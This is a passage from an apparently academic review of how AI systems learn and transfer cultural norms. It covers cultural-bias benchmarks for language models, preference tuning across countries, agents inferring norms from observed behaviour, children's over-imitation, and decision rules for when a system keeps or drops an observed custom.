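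Finally, the learner should check whether the condition that made a norm useful or harmful still holds. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries in which people of the same ethnic group, living only five kilometres away, had almost no konzo. They ate fish or forest animals, so they got more protein. Drought can also make a useful norm inadequate, because it raises the amount of cyanide in cassava, sometimes so much that the traditional methods no longer remove enough of it. In such a year, a family that soaks its cassava for all four nights could still be poisoned, and a robot that had learned only the four-night rule would not warn them.

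## Language models trained mainly on one population

Language models learn norms from their training text, and then from people who write sample answers or choose the better of two answers. Most of those people have come from Western, English-speaking populations, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). Even PRISM, a collection of preferences from 75 countries, drew more than 40% of its participants from the United States and Britain. Nine participants came from India, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe.

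Delphi, a system Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, learned to judge everyday acts from annotators in the United States. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues found that language models' answers to international surveys were closest to opinions in the United States and parts of Europe and South America. Ryan, Held and Yang reported in 2024 that preference tuning, which trains a model on people's choices between answers, can widen differences in how well the model represents people around the world.

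Suppose a household robot learned its manners in homes where everyone takes their shoes off, and now works in a country where guests keep them on. If it objects to a guest's shoes, it may lack information about the local rule. It may have that information but still judge the guest by its source culture's rule. Or it may treat wearing shoes indoors as a moral offence against the host that no local custom can excuse. A list of local rules would fix the first problem, but a robot with either of the others could still object. All three problems produce the same objection, so a test has to be designed to tell them apart.

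### Supplying the missing rule

One way to check whether a model's errors come from ignorance is to give it the rule and see whether they stop. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, which GPT-4 wrote based on an Australian guide to other cultures. In one, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's house. The model being tested must decide whether this was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral (neither keeping nor breaking the norm). It gets one of three hints: the country (India), the country with a general value (cleanliness), or the rule itself (avoid eating with the left hand). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

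| | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 62% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 59% | 82% |
| People | not tested | 92% | 96% |

Giving GPT-4 the rule removed about three quarters of its errors, so most of them probably came from not knowing the norm or failing to recall it. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories. Giving GPT-3.5 the rule removed less than a third of its errors. The human figure for country and value is rough because it comes from nine students who judged 36 stories about their own countries.

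Even when models were given the rule, many of their remaining errors came from neutral stories, where no rule applied, rather than from using a foreign standard. Five of the best models averaged 42% on these stories with the rule, while people scored 98%. A robot with this weakness would often conclude that someone had kept or broken a rule when none applied.

These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well current ones do. A newer test in *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) supplies both the local expectation and a reason to depart from it. In one example, a guest in Japan would prefer to keep his shoes on in a home where people expect him to take them off. Llama and GPT models more often allowed the guest's preference, while Mistral models were the most likely to require him to follow the custom. A designer who picks one of these models therefore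 also picks, perhaps without realising it, a policy on when people may depart from custom.

### When a custom resembles a wrong

Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, examined models' internal representations to find out whether the models treat unfamiliar customs as moral faults. A language model converts any text into a long list of numbers, which defines a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ramezani and Xu took 6,658 short descriptions of acts, such as "I protected people" and "I beat up people", which people in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled right or wrong. They found the direction *θ* that best separated the acts labelled right from those labelled wrong.

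If *h* is the model's representation of a story about etiquette, the story's closeness to "ethical" is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*h*, *θ*) = *h* · *θ* / (|*h*| |*θ*|).

For each act that is acceptable in its own country, Ramezani and Xu also calculated log(*p*(no)/*p*(yes)), which is positive if the model is more likely to call the act unacceptable than acceptable. If models judge etiquette by this Western sense of right and wrong, the correlation between the two numbers should be negative. The table gives this correlation before and after instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a model to follow requests and match people's preferences.

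| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.27 |

Tuning strengthened the link in four of the six models. Norms from North America, Europe and Central Asia were closest to "ethical", and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa were furthest. Yet the stories were about dining, visits and gifts, which have little to do with morality.

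However, the prompts didn't name the country. A model that rejects an act that is polite in Lebanon may be right about another country, so these errors don't show that it would misjudge a guest it knew to be Lebanese. A second test named the culture in its questions. One asked whether people in Poland smile a lot when they meet. The correct answer was that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact, but one model chose a warm smile. In five of the six tuned models, the wrong answers the model chose were closer to "ethical" than the correct ones it missed, though the difference was usually small.

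Ignorance could also explain this. A model with no information about Polish greetings might guess the friendliest answer. Ramezani and Xu also added some of *θ* to Llama 2 13B's representation of each story. The model then rejected fewer acceptable acts but approved more unacceptable ones, which suggests that *θ* partly makes the model more likely to approve any act. A better test for moralising would state the local rule first and then check whether the model still tends to reject acts that are far from "ethical".

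### Answers that vary too little

A model that applied one population's norms everywhere would give similar answers for every country. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, looked for this in the lessons people draw from stories. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 language-country pairs, and translated each summary into all 14 languages. Three readers of each version wrote its moral, for a total of 588 morals.

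Culture made little difference to the morals readers drew from the stories. On a scale where 1 means identical, the morals of two people reading in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and reading in the same language added only about 0.01. Even so, the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Readers still preferred GPT-4o's morals to those people wrote, so training models on such preferences might make their answers even more uniform.

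More recent models also understate how much societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested four of them on 150 everyday scenarios like those in Eriksson and colleagues' survey. The table gives the spread of each model's answers across societies as a percentage of the spread in people's answers. The figures for English prompts are calculated from the share of the shortfall that local-language prompts removed.

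| Model | Prompts in English | Prompts in local languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 45% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 42% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 46% | 58% |

The developers have since released newer models, which may do better. Changing the language improved the results, which suggests that the models had information about local norms that English prompts didn't bring out. A larger spread between societies doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a model could exaggerate one difference and miss another.

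Telling a model which country to represent can fail in this way. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measures the distance between a model's cultural profile and those of six countries, with and without such an instruction.

| Country | GPT-5, no country named | GPT-5, country named | DeepSeek V3.1, no country named | DeepSeek V3.1, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 83 | 52 | 98 |
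| France | 205 | 159 | 153 | 209 |
| India | 187 | 128 | 168 | 81 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | 154 | 126 |
| China | 237 | 181 | 258 | 180 |
| Japan | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |

Both models were closest to the United States by default. When GPT-5 was supposed to represent Iran, its distance from the United States tripled to 272, but it came no closer to Iran. It was then closest to China, at a distance of 84.

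In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, survey questions in the languages of each country studied. Its answers best matched public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. It condemned fare-dodging, tax evasion and bribery almost equally across countries, and more strongly than people do.

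### Disagreement within a country

Models can also understate how much people in the same country disagree. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real survey respondents in 12 countries and asked them to predict each person's answers. The study compares the standard deviation of the predictions with that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the model reproduced the full spread of opinion.

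Ziaei tracked one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through its training. Before any tuning, its ratio was 1.21 for five Western countries and 1.22 for the other seven. After a first round of instruction tuning, the ratios fell to 0.81 and 0.43, so in this model the gap between Western and other countries appeared during tuning. Another model family, Qwen, showed almost no such gap. The untuned Llama model's wide spread may have been partly noise, because it predicted individual answers slightly less well than always giving each question's most common answer.

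Further tuning on survey data made a later version of the model more accurate but reduced its ratio for Nigeria to 0.11. This version had to predict how 1,544 people rated wife-beating on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and it answered 1 for all of them. Respondents in Kenya gave an average answer of 3.44.

The answer "never" is a mistake as a prediction of what Kenyans think, but it is surely the better advice to a Kenyan husband, because beating harms the wife whatever her neighbours think. A value learner needs to distinguish predicting people's views from giving advice. If it can't recognise that some people accept the violence, it may also fail to predict that a woman who asks for help could be refused it.

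### Training on one country and testing on another

The most direct test of transfer would be to tune a model on one country's judgements and measure its errors in other countries. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) comes close. It gave two models 12 examples from Indonesia or the United States and tested them on everyday knowledge about Arab countries. On multiple-choice questions, the non-Arab examples could work about as well as Arab ones. When the models had to complete a text, the largest gain, of 4.3%, came from Arab examples.

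Twelve examples about Indonesia contain few facts about Arab life, so the models probably learned how to approach such questions and used information they already had. That would help with norms that the training text describes, but not with norms that nobody has written down. *CuMA* (2026) reports that a model trained on many countries lost some accuracy on demographic profiles it had not seen, with the smallest loss, 1.67%, in English-speaking countries, so transfer may be easiest where models already do well.

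Agarwal and colleagues tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey-based preferences from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested each copy against its own country's scores in a different survey, of middle managers. Tuning reduced the average error by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). In a blind comparison, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose the tuned model's answer as more typical of their country 66% of the time.

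But the copies were still very alike. The five countries' profiles were 0.494 apart on average, and the five copies were only 0.089 apart, or 18% as far. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a shift that suited several countries at once. Scoring the Indian copy against Brazil's profile, and the Brazilian copy against India's, would show how much each had learned about its own country. A different training method raised the copies' relative distance from 18% to 30%, so the data contained differences between countries that the original method had not captured.

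*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tested transfer between situations within a culture. Small models that inferred norms from repeated interactions did better in new scenarios for nearly every culture, though one model did not improve for Saudi Arabia.

### Learning answers or learning reasons

A system that has learned a country's usual answers can follow that country's rules, but to adapt a rule elsewhere, it must also have learned the rule's purpose. Most fixes for models trained mainly on one population teach only the answers.

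In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) turned each country's most common answers to 62 survey questions into statements, such as that adult children in Iraq have a duty to care for their parents. While a small model practised answering questions, GPT-4o-mini gave it 1 point for supporting a relevant statement, −1 for contradicting one and 0 for doing neither. They trained one model for each of nine countries and one for all nine together. They compared this method with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The table averages their results over the nine countries.

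| Training | Match with survey answers (higher is better) | Distance on a second questionnaire (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 246 |
| Fine-tuning, one model per country | 75.9 | 164 |
| Fine-tuning, one model for all | 79.5 | 135 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 120 |
| CultureRL, one model for all | 82.8 | 118 |

Training on nine countries together did no harm on average, and it improved the match with survey answers, possibly because the joint model saw nine times as many examples. The first test took its answers from the same survey that supplied the point system, so the second questionnaire is better evidence. On that questionnaire, the joint CultureRL model had almost no advantage.

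The model can't learn why a norm holds from points for agreement. An answer that supports care for parents earns 1 point whether the reason it gives is gratitude, religion or a lack of pensions. These reasons have different implications for an Iraqi family that moves to a country with generous pensions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) adds that reducing survey data to one answer per country erases disagreement within each country.

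CultureRL carried norms into conversation better than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned Iraqi model could choose the usual Iraqi answer to a survey question about family duty, but when asked whether someone who had cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care, it listed considerations on both sides. The CultureRL model answered yes. GPT-4o also tended to prefer CultureRL's answers, but it had been given the country's list of norms, so its preferences partly measured whether the training had worked as intended.

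Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, came closer to teaching reasons. They had a large model act out conversations set in five countries and label the intention behind each remark, then trained smaller models on both the conversations and the labels. In one example, a speaker shows interest in a colleague's project while staying humble, as people in China are expected to do with someone older or of higher status. The label states the rule and when it applies, but not what deference to seniors achieves.

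The training improved Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.60 to 0.51 on a measure where 0 means the model's answers have the same distribution as the public's. Mistral 7B barely changed, and Qwen 2.5 7B became slightly worse. A language model invented the conversations, so they may also reproduce its stereotypes.

Language models wrote the reasons in Agarwal and colleagues' training data. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred reply advises against it, citing the risk of dismissal and the stress of confrontation. The survey respondent behind this example had only chosen from fixed answers. A model trained on such replies could learn to explain a norm by a convincing purpose that nobody in the country would recognise.

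### Scores that disagree

All these results depend on scores for cultural alignment, which can be unreliable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues this point, and attempts to improve models' alignment provide further examples. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Iraq alone, its match with one survey improved from 70.8 to 75.0, but its distance from Iraq on a second questionnaire grew from 82 to 124. Whether the fine-tuning appeared to work therefore depended on which measure was used.

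Accuracy can also reward a model for ignoring minorities. Suppose 60% of a country's people approve of a custom and 40% disapprove, and a model has no way to tell who is who. If it always predicts approval, it will be right 60% of the time. If it predicts approval for a random 60% of people, it will represent the country's opinion perfectly but be right only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. Ziaei found this conflict in practice. When GPT-4o had to state how answers would be distributed and then draw from that distribution, its predictions about wife-beating regained their spread, but its accuracy fell by 12 percentage points.

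Even if a score accurately measures agreement with a national majority, that majority may be a poor target. Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries what they would do in situations like the one facing the guest in Japan, and what most people would consider appropriate. Participants agreed with each other less about their own country than about others. A robot that learned Japanese manners from foreigners could therefore seem consistent but miss disagreements that Japanese hosts would know about.

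## AI systems that learn norms by watching

Researchers have also tested AI systems that learn by observing a group directly. In one setting, an AI system watched people who could choose whether to help someone. In the other, a group strictly enforced a rule that had no purpose.

### Sharing onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much players of an online cooking game valued helping. They recruited 300 US residents, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to help more.

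Each player controls a chef who makes onion soup for 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, but the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left chef can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two sides. Helping takes time away from cooking and, because the scores are separate, earns the helper nothing.

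Participants played on the left in the first and third rounds and on the right in the second. They did not know that a computer controlled the other chef. When that chef was on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

In the first round, Latino participants shared on average 0.24 onions per soup they delivered (about one for every four soups), while White participants shared 0.14 (about one for every seven). The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so people within each group differed far more than the two averages did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in this round.

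The learner received 2,958 short recordings from the first round. Each begins when a participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Participants put the onion on the bridge in 476 recordings, or 16%.

The researchers described each moment of play with 18 numbers, such as the chef's distance from the stove and whether the other chef has an onion. A neural network turns these numbers into a reward. The program trains an agent to earn as much of this reward as it can, compares how often the agent and the participants reach each situation, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps many times.

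Oliveira and colleagues trained one agent on each group's recordings, one only on recordings of sharing, and one only on recordings of cooking. The table gives two of the rewards they recovered, on a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1.

| Training recordings | Other chef has an onion | Onion in own pot |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking only | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
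| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sharing only | 1 | 1 |

The reward for the other chef's onion is more than three times as high for Latino participants, although they shared only 1.7 times as many onions per soup. The size of a recovered reward is therefore a poor guide to how differently two groups behave. It is also unclear what the reward represents, because all the recordings come from one kitchen, and many different rewards could explain behavior in a single environment. Some participants may have wanted the other chef to have an onion, while others may only have wanted the calls for help to stop.

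### New kitchens for the same two groups

The researchers then applied the learned rewards to six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two and about the same number in one. In every kitchen, the agent trained on Latino participants valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White participants did.

This result is unsurprising, because the agents kept the rewards they had learned and every act of sharing puts an onion on the bridge. A more demanding test would compare the agents with people, but no people played in the new kitchens.

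In a second test, each agent had to decide whether to give money to a poorer agent. The researchers replaced "onion" with "resource" by hand, kept the learned rewards, and added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. Suppose a gift keeps the poorer agent solvent for one step but raises the giver's chance of running out for one step by *q*. Running out lowers the giver's total reward by 2, because the giver loses a reward of 1 and receives the penalty. The agent trained on Latino participants gains by giving if 0.27 is greater than 2*q*, so it accepts an added risk of up to 13.5 percentage points. The other agent accepts up to only 4 points.

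The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often, but the experiment again included no people. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether Latino and White participants differ in the same way when they play the donation game. They warn that one game may not capture a culture's values, and cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher framed it as a local tradition of giving gifts.

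Both tests cover new situations for the same group, so neither measures how an agent adapts to another culture. To measure that, researchers could have the agent trained on Latino participants play with White participants and see how quickly it adapts. But the agent would have few norms to keep or drop, because nobody in the game objects when a player refuses to share. The agent learned a tendency to help, which may or may not reflect a norm.

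### Other reasons the groups may have differed

Men helped more than women in the first round, and this effect was about twice as large as the difference between the groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the White ones. If being Latino adds *g* onions per soup and being male adds 2*g*, the different proportions of men add 0.26 × 2*g* = 0.52*g* to the gap, or about a third of the total of 1.52*g*. The groups still differed when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but the researchers trained the agents on each group's recordings without adjusting for these factors, so the "Latino" reward partly reflects that group's higher proportion of men.

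The measure could also mislead, because a slow cook can look more generous than a fast one. Someone who shares one onion and delivers two soups scores 0.5, while someone who shares one and delivers four scores 0.25. Participants also received two dollars whatever their score, so those who cared little about points gave up little by sharing. The researchers did not ask participants what they believed about the other chef, and anyone who guessed that it was a computer had less reason to help.

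Recent experience also affected how much people shared. In the second round, the computer helped a randomly chosen half of the participants. Those people shared about twice as many onions in the third round as in the first, while the others' sharing hardly changed. A learner trained on the third round would have inferred that the people who received help valued helping more, although their cultural background had not changed.

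Cultural background was also a poor predictor of how individuals behaved. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in helping. A household robot that guessed its owner's generosity from these traits would often be wrong.

### A discussion with a hidden rule

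Wynn and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a group enforces a rule that benefits no one. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, joins two copies of GPT-5 nano as a newcomer to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The two copies know a hidden rule about how to write messages. If the newcomer's last message follows the rule, they share their answers and reasoning, which help it answer correctly. Otherwise, they send only "No response."

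The researchers wrote 48 such rules. They adapted 38 from ordinary writing instructions, such as including a musical note, using exactly three paragraphs or opening with "Great question!" The other ten use made-up words. For example, a message may have to begin with "gramblix" or replace every "and" with "drendal". These rules are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data, so it has to learn them from the group. The newcomer only observes at first, and participates more and more over 50 questions.

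Even with a record of the last ten discussions, the newcomer answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, well below its score when the others always replied. It also rarely followed the rule, even when it used a much stronger Claude Sonnet model.

Wynn and colleagues then added a module that rewrites the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four designs.

| Module | How it works |
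|---|---|
| Direct edit | Rewrites the message to resemble those in past discussions |
| Infer and edit | States the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer |
| Theory of mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule is, then revises its own guess |

Direct edit worked best on average, with 61% of messages following the rule, although it never states the rule. Results also varied with the model inside the module, averaging 69% for Gemma 4 31B, 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano.

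Some of the improvement may have come from some modules being told that there was a rule to find, rather than from their design. The newcomer's own instructions were to restart the conversation if others wouldn't engage, and didn't mention a hidden rule. The instructions for three of the modules did mention one, and two of those also suggested looking for required words or symbols.

Some failures probably came from writing the message rather than learning the rule. Modules did well when the rule required one added symbol or phrase, but messages followed rules about exact counts only 17% of the time. A model can learn that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Such errors can't explain why Qwen3 8B with direct edit followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time but followed the same rule for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. The two rules differ only in the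 made-up word, so the model's success depended on details that have nothing to do with understanding norms.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

A learner also shouldn't mistake people's personal habits for rules. Wynn and colleagues gave individual group members quirks that the group did not enforce. The newcomer copied these quirks along with the rule, and the modules that followed the rule best also tended to copy the most quirks. Many modules copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. The two designs that gave the most weight to refusals, contrastive and theory of mind, copied quirks somewhat less.

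Copying every habit can be sensible when there is no penalty for it. If a refusal lowers an agent's score by 10 and copying a habit lowers it by 1, the agent should copy any habit that has more than a 10% chance of being required. But the modules also output the wrong rule. In one discussion, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The theory-of-mind module's version required every message to include a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

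To penalize copying, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and the module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet before answering. A newcomer that could tell the rule from the quirks would have left out the sonnet. Instead, accuracy and rule-following fell steeply with nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half.

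Because the fall was largest for the models that had copied most before, Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying. This inference is reasonable but indirect. A fourteen-line poem also makes up much of what the learner reads, so it might have made a single required symbol harder to notice.

The newcomer ran on a small model, which limits what the experiment shows about stronger systems, although larger models did the inferring inside some modules. The theory-of-mind module also received the members' messages without clear labels showing who wrote them, which made it harder to detect that only one member used a star. The artificial rules make the task harder than real life, where a robot entering a home already has some idea of what people care about, but the task is easier in that the group has one rule and refuses to answer every time the newcomer breaks it.

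More capable newcomers also struggle, even when sanctions are much clearer. In NormGym, Li and colleagues put models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol into simulated cafés and shops with 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. A red X immediately marks anyone who breaks a rule. After 200 steps of learning, the best language model finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. Models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned, and extra training barely improved this. A care robot with the same weakness would have to break each rule itself, and offend residents, to learn it.

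### Children who copy needless actions

Children copy even unnecessary actions, a tendency psychologists call *over-imitation*. In a 2005 experiment by Horner and Whiten, an adult poked a stick into two openings of a box, although only the second led to the reward. When the box was transparent, chimpanzees skipped the useless step, but children still copied it.

Children seem to copy unnecessary actions for reasons other than believing that they work. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that 62% of children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and older children did so more. Children who had copied an action later rated it as more irrational than did those who hadn't. One explanation is that when an adult does something pointless, children take it as a sign that people are supposed to do the task that way.

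If so, children should stop copying when they have a good reason to. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers copied needless actions less when doing so would destroy someone else's belongings. Wynn and colleagues contrast this selectivity with their models' behaviour, but the children could avoid harming another person by copying less, while the models would only have produced shorter output.

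When imitating leaves the children themselves worse off, the results are mixed. Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Do children imitate even when it is costly?*, tested children aged four to six, who could take home any marshmallows they collected. Two groups watched an adult build a small tower from marshmallows and craft sticks and then take only the top marshmallow. One group was told that the adult was building a tower, and the other that the adult was collecting marshmallows. A third group saw no demonstration. The table gives totals for two attempts.

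| What children saw | Actions matching the adult's, out of 24 | Children who took all 10 marshmallows |
|---|---|---|
| "Building a tower" | 18.0 | 14% |
| "Collecting marshmallows" | 17.2 | 19% |
| No demonstration | 2.9 | 40% |

Children copied the building steps just as closely when the stated goal was to collect marshmallows, though the steps did not help with that. Copying did not have to leave a child with fewer marshmallows, because the child could take the tower apart afterwards, and some did. But children who thought the goal was to build a tower were significantly less likely to take all the marshmallows than those who saw no demonstration. Zhao and colleagues note that many children may have been shy about taking sweets, since most of those who saw no demonstration also left some behind.

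Children are therefore more selective than the models in some situations, but they sometimes keep copying even when it puts them at a disadvantage. They also consider what the adult is trying to do and whom their actions might hurt. A learner that was selective in the same way would need some understanding of purposes and harm to decide which habits to drop.

### Would anyone have objected?

Wynn and colleagues argue that models need to determine whether the group would have sanctioned a message without a given behaviour. A newcomer that always includes the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" will always get a reply, so it will never learn that three of them are unnecessary.

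It could find out with two messages. In the first, it leaves out the star and "side". If the others reply, the rule must concern the lightning bolt or "velmish". In the second, it also leaves out "velmish". If the others reply again, the rule concerns the lightning bolt. Because each message halves the number of candidate rules, four messages would be enough for 16 candidates.

People's reactions are less reliable. Suppose people object to only half of all violations, and a robot initially assigns a 50% chance that a greeting is required. If it omits the greeting three times and nobody objects, the chance that the greeting is required is still 0.5<sup>3</sup>/(0.5<sup>3</sup> + 1), or 11%. Where people prefer gossip to open objections, the robot would learn even less from silence.

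Some tests are also too dangerous to run. A robot can skip a greeting to see whether anyone objects, but it shouldn't run the same test by serving manioc without the usual wait or driving on the other side of the road. It would have to know roughly what a rule protects before deciding whether it is safe to break. Watching people break rules carries less risk, but the models in NormGym were especially bad at learning this way.

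A learner that passed all these tests would have learned which behaviour a group enforces, but not what those norms do for people, such as which of the two taboos in Köster and colleagues' experiment protects against poison. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) implies that the learner would still have learned the group's norms completely, because the paper treats calling an action normative as equivalent to saying that a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning support it.

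Measuring how well people fare doesn't show whether a norm is arbitrary either, because sanctions affect welfare. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, newcomers that follow the rule answer more questions correctly. A learner that looked only at results might conclude that using a lightning bolt improves reasoning, when it only gets the others to reply. To separate the two effects, the learner would have to compare newcomers that use the symbol with those that don't in a group that answers everyone. For a human norm, it would need a place where people no longer punish those who break the norm, and a way to measure whether breaking it still leaves people worse off.

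## Proposals for what an AI system should do with an observed norm

A care robot has to act without waiting for researchers to compare communities that punish a breach of a rule with communities that don't. When a visitor arrives or a resident falls ill, it has to follow the rule it learned, serve only the rule's purpose, or do as local people do. Even with a good estimate of what the rule does, it needs a way to decide how to act on that estimate.

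### Choosing while unsure what a rule does

As before, the choice depends on the probability *p* that a rule protects people in the deployment culture. If *A* is the loss from dropping a protective rule and *B* the loss from imposing an idle one, the system should keep the rule if

*p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

Suppose *A* is 20 and *B* is 5, so the threshold is 0.2. If evidence from several societies puts *p* at 0.1, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 from dropping the rule and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from keeping it, so the system should drop it.

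It could also ask local people first. If they could say for certain whether the rule protects anyone, the system would avoid both errors, so their answer would be worth anything up to 2. If they are right only 80% of the time, following their answer has an expected loss of

0.1 × 0.2 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.3,

and asking is worth 0.7. If they are right 60% of the time, asking is worth nothing. Even a "yes" would raise *p* only to 0.14, and the system would drop the rule anyway. Local people can usually say whether a custom exists, but the Fijian mothers who disagreed about what shark meat does to a baby show that they may not know how it works.

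Replacing the rule with something that serves the same purpose is sometimes better than keeping or dropping it. If a substitute gives the same protection with a loss of 1, the system should use it, since the other two options have losses of 2 and 4.5.

The formula assumes that a rule either protects people or does nothing, but some long-lived norms, such as genital cutting, injure them. It also adds up losses without accounting for who bears them. Researchers disagree about how a system should handle such cases, and about whose judgement should set the numbers.

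### Work out local rules from the reasons

One approach is to treat a norm as evidence of what people care about, then work out what would serve that concern locally. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people's preferences derive from their values and reasons. If they are right, a robot that learns only that a family wants its water boiled misses the more useful fact that the family wants to avoid illness.

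This approach can help people whose community lacks a rule it needs. If a village's well becomes contaminated and nobody there boils water, a robot that has learned why people elsewhere boil theirs will avoid serving contaminated water, while one that copies the neighbours will serve it.

But people often can't give the reasons for what they do. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* describes research on expert bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. The experts were unaware of some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with comments such as "it is the Hadza way". A system that kept only the steps somebody could explain might make a worse bow. Welfare is also hard to calculate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a system trying to maximise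 overall well-being might need extensive simulations and a lot of information about people's preferences.

A cautious system could keep a step until it knew what the step was for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't presume certainty about a person's values or carry preferences from one context to another without good reason. For an easy precaution, with *A* at 20 and *B* at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 2.4%, so even a small chance of protection justifies keeping the step. This policy works for the wait that makes manioc safe, but a robot that followed it and brought 100 idle customs into a home would impose a total burden of 50.

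### Follow what the community enforces

A system could instead learn which behaviour the local community punishes and avoid it, without trying to work out why it is punished. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her colleagues call the skill this requires *normative competence*. Li and colleagues describe it as detecting sanctions, working out which behaviour caused them, and adjusting both what one does and what one punishes.

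Leibo and colleagues provide a theory of norms that fits this approach. They suggest that people mostly act by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They define norms by what a community approves and punishes, so a norm doesn't have to be fair or efficient. The theory describes people, but a designer who adopted it as a standard for machines would not have to define welfare.

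An AI system has a practical reason to follow the norms it observes. Groups rely on shared norms to coordinate, and a newcomer that ignores them gets in other people's way. In Li and colleagues' simulated cafés and shops, the other members took longer to reach their goals and earned less reward when the newcomer was a weaker model.

Current systems are much better at following norms than at discovering them. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 44% of tests when it had to infer the rule, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. The best human performance, on half of the norms, was 88%. Writing down its rules could therefore help a care home avoid many mistakes. It would also reduce the risk that a robot copies residents' personal habits along with the rules, as the models tested by Wynn and colleagues did.

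The system could help enforce harmful norms. On Leibo and colleagues' account, conventions persist because of precedent, and people can change them only by acting together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a village of 100 people will abandon a rule once half of its members stop enforcing it, and 40 have already stopped, so ten more are enough. If 50 AI systems join the village and enforce whatever they see others enforce, half of the members is now 75, and 35 more people have to stop.

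Leibo and colleagues deny the general charge that appropriateness is inherently conservative. People often demand reform by appealing to their identity, and informal disapproval helped make smoking in public unacceptable quickly. A system that tracked enforcement would eventually adopt the new norm, but in the village it would resist the change until the change had nearly succeeded.

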